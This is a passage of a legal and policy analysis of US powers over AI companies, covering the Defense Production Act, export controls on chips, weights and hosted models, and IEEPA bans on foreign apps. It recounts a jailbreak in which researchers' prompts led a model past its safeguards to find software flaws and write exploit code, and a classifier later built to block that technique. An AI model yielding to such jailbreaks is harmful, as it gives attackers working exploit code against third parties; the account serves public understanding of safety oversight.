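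Most of these reporting requirements fit the statute well. Section 705 refers to requiring "reports and the keeping of such records" and sets no limit on how often reports can be required. A buyer of military equipment also has an obvious interest in knowing whether it works. The argument is weaker for tests of whether a model helps terrorists to make biological weapons. Commerce wrote that the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter such dangers. That seems strained, because the results are more naturally used to decide whether a company should release the model, and the Act does not let the government make that decision. Commerce could have relied more on the Act's definition of national defence, which includes homeland security.

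Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded the Act. She accepted that section 705 is broad, but pointed out that the president can use it only to administer or enforce the rest of the statute, whose purpose is to make sure critical goods are available for defence. Past presidents had used the Act for shortages of goods such as minerals, vaccines and masks, but AI was not in short supply. She thought the reports would mostly help officials design future regulation. She also objected that the order pursued aims with little connection to defence, such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content.

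The last objection does not apply to the reports required by section 4.2, which concern training, the security of weights and dangerous capabilities. Discrimination and labelling appear elsewhere in the order. Mehra's point about shortages is stronger as history than as a reading of section 705, because Congress expressly authorised studies of industry's capabilities, and an agency can study those without a shortage. She also suggested that compliance might cost enough for courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast significance. A cost that large is hard to believe given Commerce's figure of 5,000 hours.

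Her alternative suggests that the dispute is mostly about justification. She thought Trump could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if he presented the order as a defence against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a clear connection to defence capabilities, a specific threat, and measures tied to a tangible need. Commerce's proposed rule seems intended to meet the first requirement, since it gives a defence reason for each kind of report.

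A better objection is that the duty was permanent. Commerce has usually used section 705 for one-off studies, and its last assessment of the American AI sector before Biden's order dates from 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, but quarterly reports with open-ended questions look more like supervision than a survey, and they are hard to square with the requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance. The quarterly duty would probably still have survived a challenge, with the catch-all category most at risk.

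### The threat to make Anthropic supply Claude

The power in Title I is much more coercive. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to these restrictions, but in January Hegseth had directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

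The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that how the law applies depends on what the government demands. He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I and compared several possible orders.

The government could require Anthropic to process the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers'. Agencies regularly use the priorities power this way, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein considered it well established. Biden's reporting duty also makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI. But faster service would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the Pentagon would still get the same product as other customers, with Anthropic's restrictions in place.

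The government and Anthropic would disagree about whether Claude without the contractual limits is an existing product. The government would argue that Claude has the same weights and abilities whatever the contract permits, so it is asking for an existing product on new terms. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody, so the Pentagon is demanding something the company does not make.

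The statute is unclear on whether the government can demand a new product. Federal emergency and homeland security officials have taken the view that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have needed to say so plainly. The regulations give Anthropic some protection, because a company may refuse a priority order for an item it does not supply or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But both exceptions apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", so the administration could remove them.

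The government could avoid some of these difficulties by using the allocations power, which allows the president to set conditions. Rozenshtein thought this language arguably favoured the government, though neither side was certain to win. There is reason to be more doubtful, because officials used allocations during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, and agencies have barely used the power since. Setting conditions on who receives a scarce metal is quite different from ordering a company to rewrite a software licence, and Anthropic could supply the Pentagon without reducing anyone else's supply.

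The government might also demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its reluctance to help with weapons or surveillance. A model with different weights and behaviour looks much more like a new product. Officials could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item, but a court might want clearer statutory language before accepting that this covers forcing a company to alter its model.

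The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The DPA expressly allows compulsion, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case. But if choosing how to train a model is a form of editorial judgement, forced retraining could violate the First Amendment by making Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes.

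Of the three demands, Hegseth would have had no use for the one with the firmest legal basis, and the most intrusive would have been the easiest to challenge. The threat may still have been useful to him, because a company that defies an order risks criminal penalties. Anthropic would therefore probably have complied under protest and asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take days. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The threat was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, since the Act would have required him to treat the company's technology as important to the national defence.

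### Ordering a company to stop or to test

The Defense Production Act lets the government restrict companies as well as boost production, though Biden's critics often said it was only about production. Rationing always restricts somebody. When officials sent copper to arms factories during the Korean War, civilian manufacturers had to do without it. The Institute for Law & AI described two ways the government could use Title I to slow down AI. It could allocate chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or it could order companies to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models.

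The Act's history counts against rationing chips in this way. In 1953 Congress generally ended the power to allocate goods in civilian markets, keeping it only for shortages in which defence demand would otherwise cause hardship. The findings the statute requires therefore concern scarcity, not danger. A president could perhaps make them about advanced chips, but hardly about a finished model, which its owner can copy at almost no cost.

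Ordering other work first may also fail to stop training, because a priority order displaces only the work that conflicts with it. A developer with spare computers could fill the order and continue training. To stop a large training run, the government would need to order and pay for enough genuine defence work to occupy most of the company's machines. Title I might not be available for this much longer, as a House bill would limit it to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

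Section 102 of the Act also bans hoarding. Once the president has publicly designated a material as scarce, no one may accumulate more of it than a business reasonably needs. In principle this could apply to chips, but a developer using all its chips for training would have the obvious defence that it needs them.

It is less clear whether the government can compel testing. A company that has never tested its model for hacking skills has no results to hand over under section 705. The power to inspect "property" might let government testers examine the model themselves, if a court accepted that model weights are property and that running a model counts as inspecting it. That reading stretches a clause that mainly concerns books, records and premises, and a judge could easily say that an inspection means looking at what is already there.

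The government could instead try to buy the tests by placing a priority order for an evaluation with the developer. The developer would be able to do the work, but if it tested models only for its own purposes and did not sell testing, it could cite the same regulation that protects it from orders for products it does not supply. Commerce could again direct otherwise. Mehra objected to Biden's order, but she listed among the president's lawful options a requirement that developers evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defence networks and critical infrastructure. She did not tie that option to a particular clause of the Act, and it goes further than anything section 4.2 required.

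## Whether weights, chips and access to a model can be controlled as exports

The Defense Production Act gives officials no clear way to stop a company from releasing a model. Export law does let them block transactions, because a transaction that needs a licence is illegal until the government grants one. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). This power applies only to exports, and a shipment of chips is much more clearly an export than a conversation with a chatbot is.

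### What counts as an export

In the simplest case, an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Emailing a controlled file to Paris is an export, just as shipping a crate there is. The rules also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so the Commerce Department can still regulate an item after it has left the United States.

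"Technology" has a narrower meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. It means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, as a blueprint is needed to produce an engine. An official who wants to control something as technology should therefore be able to name the item it is for.

A release is an act that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, for example by letting them inspect it. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad. If the release happens inside the United States, the law treats it as a deemed export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A chip designer in California who shows controlled design files to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported them to China. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce explained in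 a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not one either, because it reveals nothing.

| Transaction | What the other party gets | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A company ships chips to a data centre abroad | The chips | Export |
| A foreign customer rents computing time on chips that stay where they are | The results of its own computing | Not an export, according to Commerce's advice since 2009 |
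| A developer copies weights to a server abroad | The whole model | Export |
| A developer in California lets a Canadian employee handle the weights | The whole model | Probably a deemed export |
| Someone abroad downloads weights that the developer has published | The whole model | Generally outside the rules |
| Someone abroad sends a prompt to a model on a US server | An answer | In dispute since June 2026 |

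Chips are ordinary goods, and export law handles them well. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, but the US Commerce Department asserts control over those too, because the factories use American technology.

Weights also fit export controls, and Rozenshtein considered them the clearest fit of any part of a model because they are the technology itself. But when a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a control on exporting them does not affect people who use the model through a website. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published weights, export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

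### The AI Diffusion Rule

From October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for advanced chips going to China and a limited number of other countries. Officials reviewed each proposed sale by considering the item, the recipient and the intended use. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, would have extended the licence requirement to advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then relaxed it by different amounts for different countries and companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as a tiered, worldwide licensing framework.

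The 18 close allies in the top tier could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier and remained largely cut off. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each had a quota. Commerce measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The standard quota was 790 million TPP in total through 2027. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, scores about 15,800, so a middle-tier country could have imported roughly 50,000 of them over three years, fewer than some developers were planning to put in a single data centre.

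The rule also let a large American cloud company get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. In return, the company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7% of it in any one middle-tier country.

Commerce needed no new statute for any of this, because ECRA lets it require export licences and set their terms. If Commerce requires a licence for every destination and announces in advance how much it will approve for each, it in practice decides how much AI computing each country may have. Commerce came close to rationing the world's supply of chips under export law, without the finding of scarcity that the Defense Production Act requires for rationing them at home. The main restraint was political, because the middle tier included friendly governments and large customers.

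The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time, under a new classification, 4E091. The classification covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Commerce did not control published weights, for what *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes as practical reasons. This is an odd result, because a developer could escape the control by publishing the weights of even its most dangerous model.

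Even this rule did not treat ordinary use of a model as an export. A company would have needed permission to copy its weights to a server in India, but customers in India could have kept using the model running on a server in Virginia.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026, though many accounts treat the announcement as the end of it. A control on model weights was therefore still in the regulations, but unenforced, when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. Reviving it would not have done what the government wanted, because Anthropic's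 customers never received the weights.

### Chip licences with conditions, and the gap for rented chips

After May 2025 the administration relied more on conditions in chip licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for licences. In January 2026 Commerce said it would consider sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, to China case by case. Its conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The revenue share is hard to reconcile with the law, since ECRA forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences.

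Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule under IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. Commerce has not finalized the rule. Without it, cloud companies could follow advice on cloud computing from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009). In the passages Timewell quotes, officials concluded that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit anything to the user and does not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

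Commerce narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026, in the rule that also removed the Diffusion Rule. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share their work across a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's jobs between buildings. The rule makes an exception for the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file reports.

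The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. That description fits new shipments, where the controlled item is still a chip that crosses a border. It fits less well when the chips are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting enough computing power to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to get one. The law firm Morrison Foerster called some of the government's assertions about those older arrangements contestable.

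The law firm Wiley explains Commerce's 2009 position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company does not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreigners to use, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the November rule narrows this position without entirely overturning it. Commerce had already disregarded the position five months before the rule, in its letter to Anthropic.

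### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who were using it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, then found a way to get round some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's report reached the government, and Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

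Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) gives its main sentence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that until further notice it must apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer of either model, including deemed exports, to any destination or foreign person anywhere. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

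Lutnick relied on two provisions. One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets Commerce tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will obtain the item. The other, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is part of ECRA and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to an expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce had never used that power. The letter cited a risk of diversion to foreign spies but gave no facts to support it.

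Just Security pointed out that a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new, since Commerce's earlier "is informed" letters had usually concerned chips or chipmaking equipment for particular Chinese buyers. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that evening. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while evaluating them.

The two sides gave different accounts of why this had happened. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said officials had asked Anthropic to hold the models back and failed to persuade it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive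 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

Anthropic later tested eight models on the one flaw for which Fable had written attack code, and reported that all eight, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. This is the most specific evidence either side has published, though it comes from a company that badly wanted its product back. The tests suggest that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence on whether someone could have used a similar trick to get something worse, which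 a security official would reasonably have worried about.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces much of the disagreement to two ways of deciding when to control a model. Officials can control a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, in which case Anthropic's tests are close to decisive. Or they can control any model that has a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. The second approach would cover nearly every frontier model, but there is a serious case for it because a government cannot take back an ability that has already spread. Commerce has not said which approach it used.

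Officials may also have had another motive. Semafor reported that they were concerned about Anthropic giving Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. That concern would fit a provision about foreign military intelligence much better than a jailbreak does. It would also have justified a much smaller order that named the partner. Hoefer cautions that a related report of a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos rested on a single source, and that Anthropic denied anyone had raised the matter with it.

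### Partial permission and withdrawal

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let more than 100 listed American institutions use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls on Fable stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

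Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and sends them to an older model instead. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and staff for joint research.

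Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He said in a statement, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports. He did not say that requiring one had been a mistake. Fox Business reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

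If the letter was meant to make Anthropic fix a safeguard and cooperate more closely, it worked quickly. Its drawbacks are harder to measure. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, argued in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own. He gave night vision equipment, satellites and encryption as earlier examples. European officials were already complaining to Washington about their dependence on its decisions. Reinsch was just as worried about controls that are too weak, and did not think there was a clearly better choice.

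### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce has not published its legal reasoning. For the letter to have been lawful as applied to Anthropic's customers, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Fable is an item that the EAR cover, as either technology or software.
2. When Fable answers a prompt, Anthropic sends or releases that item to the user.
3. If the user is abroad, or is a foreign person in the United States, this is an export or a deemed export.
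4. No exclusion applies.
5. Commerce may require a licence for such exports to every foreigner in the world.

Fable could plausibly be a covered item, but the question is unsettled. Mayer Brown wrote that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology must also be information for making or using some other item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was. Software for breaking into computers would have been the obvious candidate.

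The weakest step is the claim that an answer hands over the model. A user types a question, gets text back and never sees the model's weights, source code or design. Commerce's past advice also counts against the claim. In 2009 it concluded that cloud computing services are outside the EAR as long as the provider does not itself export controlled software or technology (DeButts 2014), and in 2011 it applied this to questions about deemed exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) then considered programs that customers use entirely in the cloud and never download, which is close to how people use Fable. Mayer Brown reads the three opinions together to mean that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the government's website when Lutnick wrote his letter. In January the House had also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security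 Act, to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

Commerce could reply that these opinions answered particular companies' questions about older services. A cloud photo editor returns the user's own picture, whereas a frontier model might give the user a working attack on a bank. That difference is a good reason to want a new rule, but a weaker reason to think the existing rule already treats frontier models differently, because the definition of release depends on what the user learns about the technology, not on how dangerous the service is.

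Commerce is also likely to argue that access to a model may amount to release, because users can copy the model through distillation. They ask it a vast number of questions and train a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

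The comparison is useful but a little too favorable to Anthropic, because reconstructing source code is slow and difficult, while developers already use distillation on a large scale. Still, distillation produces a different model that imitates the first one, and it does not move the original weights. It also takes many queries, so it could justify controls on customers caught doing it, but most of Fable's users were asking for help with ordinary work.

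The rule about object code helps Anthropic only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code to another country, such as Canada, is an export like any other. For users abroad, the outcome therefore depends on whether Anthropic sent them anything that the rules control, and the 2014 opinion is much more useful to the company than the comparison with object code.

**Whether the model was already published.** The EAR exclude published information and software. According to Harvard Law Review, this exclusion plausibly covers Fable because Anthropic had made it so widely available. The obvious objection is that Anthropic published access to Fable but kept the model secret. Commerce would have difficulty making that objection, because if using Fable is not the same as receiving it, there was no release to control. If it is the same, Anthropic had arguably already released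 Fable to the public three days before the letter. Commerce could still argue that Anthropic's terms of use are too restrictive for this to count as publication. The exclusion would not help Anthropic with Mythos, which only selected partners had received.

**Whether the order could cover everyone.** Section 744.22 covers military intelligence services in a short list of countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for all foreign persons regardless of country or purpose. Commerce's approach has some merit, because spies hide their identities and could easily have evaded an order limited to customers in China and Russia. But the same reasoning would justify extending almost any control on listed countries to the whole world. The second provision Lutnick cited has no list of countries, but in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House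 members asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that go with it.

To get around the problem of release, Rozenshtein suggested that the model's individual answers might count as technology. If Fable explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer may be information needed to develop a controlled item, and the user has clearly received it. This seems to be the best legal argument for controlling a hosted model, and it would apply equally to an engineer who emailed the same instructions.

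This theory does not support the letter Lutnick sent, though. He required licences for the models as a whole and did not mention any category of answer. Nearly all of Fable's output has nothing to do with controlled items, and answers that nobody has asked for yet are at most "potential access". To justify a complete ban this way, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. A better order would have required a licence only for giving certain kinds of answer to foreign users. Anthropic could have complied by improving its filters, which it did anyway, and kept the models running.

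Mayer Brown pointed to another route, the EAR's 0Y521 holding category for new technologies that are not yet on the control list. Commerce could use it to publish technical criteria that apply to every developer. That would have answered the complaint that Commerce had singled out one company, but it would not have made remote use of a model count as an export.

The letter was probably lawful in stopping foreign employees from handling the weights, but probably unlawful as applied to customers. Congress has limited judicial review of export orders, however, which might have prevented a court from ruling that application unlawful.

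### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court. It was negotiating with the government every day, had confidentially filed to go public, and was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply chain risk.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue, filing its complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, who could not lawfully have used Fable under the letter even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. In its complaint, Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to set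 the directive aside and said it would seek an order suspending it in the meantime.

Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which IEEPA protects from control. That second argument was less useful because Lutnick had cited ECRA and the EAR rather than IEEPA. Legion's simpler argument, about whether its Canadian developers had received an export, was better.

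Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the question. The government had withdrawn the directive, which left the court nothing to set aside. It lifted the controls one week after Legion filed, well within the 60 days it normally has to answer a complaint in federal court. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules.

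## Emergency economic powers and the blocking of foreign AI applications

Export controls cover technology that leaves the United States. Officials can act against technology that comes in, such as a Chinese chatbot, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Commerce Department rules based on it. By 2024, IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

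### What IEEPA allows and what it exempts

The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. Courts very rarely question the declaration, and it does not have to be recent. President Biden's plan to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers relied on an emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks.

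The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Property includes goods, bank accounts, contracts and services, and the interest can be much less than ownership. The harshest measure is blocking, which leaves the owner with the title but bars Americans from dealing in the property without a Treasury licence. The Treasury can also ban particular services, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based ones, as Harvard Law Review notes. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

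Two exceptions to IEEPA matter for AI. The president may not use the act to regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of information or informational materials. An amendment by Representative Howard Berman added the exception for informational materials in 1988, after officials had seized foreign books and magazines. Congress extended it to any format or medium in 1994, and lawyers often call both exceptions the Berman exceptions. The Treasury reads the one for informational materials narrowly, as protecting only works that exist when the transaction takes place. It therefore covers an existing film but not one still to be made to order. On that reading, a chatbot's answers might get no protection, since each is written on request.

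### The Commerce Department's rules on foreign technology

In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. His order, Executive Order 13873, let the commerce secretary prohibit risky transactions. In January 2021 the Commerce Department issued the rules for doing so, known as the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules.

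Under these rules, a transaction is any acquisition, import, transfer, installation or use of such technology, or any dealing in it, including continuing activities such as software updates and hosting an app for download. A foreign adversary is a foreign government or person with a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to American security. The 2021 rules named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela. The rules cover any supplier that an adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, including every company based in China, even if it is wholly private. They listed technology "integral to" AI among the things Commerce could review.

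A review of a particular company runs as follows:

1. Commerce opens the review on its own initiative or after a referral, for instance from another agency.
2. It asks whether the technology comes from a supplier with ties to an adversary, and whether the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.
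3. If it thinks so, it consults other agencies and sends the company an initial determination. The company has 30 days to rebut it or to propose safeguards.
4. After consulting the agencies again, Commerce prohibits the transaction, permits it, or permits it on conditions. It is supposed to finish within 180 days, but the secretary can take longer.

Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of transactions. Both routes are much slower than the letter that stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026.

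### The 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat

In August 2020, before the rules were in place, Trump issued separate orders against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and WeChat, the messaging and payments app owned by another Chinese company, Tencent. Both orders relied on IEEPA and the 2019 emergency. In September, Commerce said it would prohibit app stores from distributing or updating the apps, and American companies from hosting them or carrying their traffic. Federal judges blocked all of these prohibitions before they took effect.

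| Case | Date in 2020 | What the judge stopped | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, California | 19 September | All the WeChat prohibitions | Serious questions under the First Amendment |
| *TikTok v. Trump*, Washington | 27 September | The app store ban | Both IEEPA exceptions |
| *Marland v. Trump*, Pennsylvania | 30 October | The bans on hosting and other technical services for TikTok | The exception for informational materials |
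| *TikTok v. Trump*, Washington | 7 December | The remaining TikTok prohibitions | Both exceptions, and failure to consider alternatives |

The main issue in the WeChat case was constitutional. Many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app, because their relatives in China could not use Western ones. Judge Laurel Beeler accepted that China posed a threat in general, but she saw little evidence that banning WeChat for everyone would address it. The government had narrower options, such as keeping the app off official devices.

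In the TikTok case, the government argued that it was regulating business services, not speech. Judge Carl Nichols answered that the statute also forbids indirect regulation, and that the purpose of cutting off the services was to stop Americans from using TikTok to share videos and messages. The government also argued that the exception for communications that transfer nothing of value did not cover users' messages, because TikTok profits from people's activity. Nichols thought that reading would leave almost nothing of the exception. In *Marland*, three people who earned money from their videos won on similar reasoning.

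These were preliminary rulings by trial judges. Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided how the exceptions apply to an app, and the question is still open.

### The 2024 statute and the year without enforcement

Congress could avoid the exceptions because they limit only what a president does under IEEPA. In April 2024 it passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which forbade American companies to distribute or host TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The maximum fine was $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for an app with 170 million American users. The president could add other apps after a public notice and a report to Congress.

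The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act on 17 January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They found that the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China was enough to justify the Act, and stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might manipulate what people saw. The ruling therefore gives more support to a ban based on where users' data goes than to one based on a foreign model's political slant.

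TikTok shut down for a few hours that weekend. On his first day in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified progress towards a sale. Trump instead postponed enforcement five times, and his attorney general assured Apple and Google that they were breaking no law. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the Act would still treat the company as controlled by a foreign adversary.

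The ban failed in 2020 because the president lacked the legal power to impose it, and in 2025 because he did not want to use the power he then had. But it did force a change of ownership almost two years after Congress acted.

### Why the Kaspersky ban and the car rule lasted

In June 2024 Commerce used the ICTS rules for the first time to ban a company's products, those of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. A 2017 directive had already required federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software from their systems. Commerce was concerned that the Russian government could use the software to steal files or plant malicious code, because antivirus software can read nearly everything on a computer and receives constant updates. Commerce rejected the safeguards Kaspersky proposed. New sales had to stop in July and updates at the end of September. People who kept using the software faced no penalty.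 Kaspersky closed its American business, and no court blocked the ban.

The connected-vehicle rule, which Commerce published in January 2025, covers a class of products. From model year 2027 it bans passenger cars containing certain Chinese or Russian software for communications or automated driving, and from model year 2030 it bans the communications hardware too. Carmakers must trace their suppliers and declare that they comply. Commerce asked for comments twice before it finished the rule.

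Both measures were in a stronger legal position than the 2020 orders. People don't use antivirus software or a car's modem mainly to talk to other people, so the exceptions for communications and information covered less of what the measures restricted. Commerce had also documented its evidence, heard from the companies and considered alternatives, which Nichols had faulted it for failing to do with TikTok.

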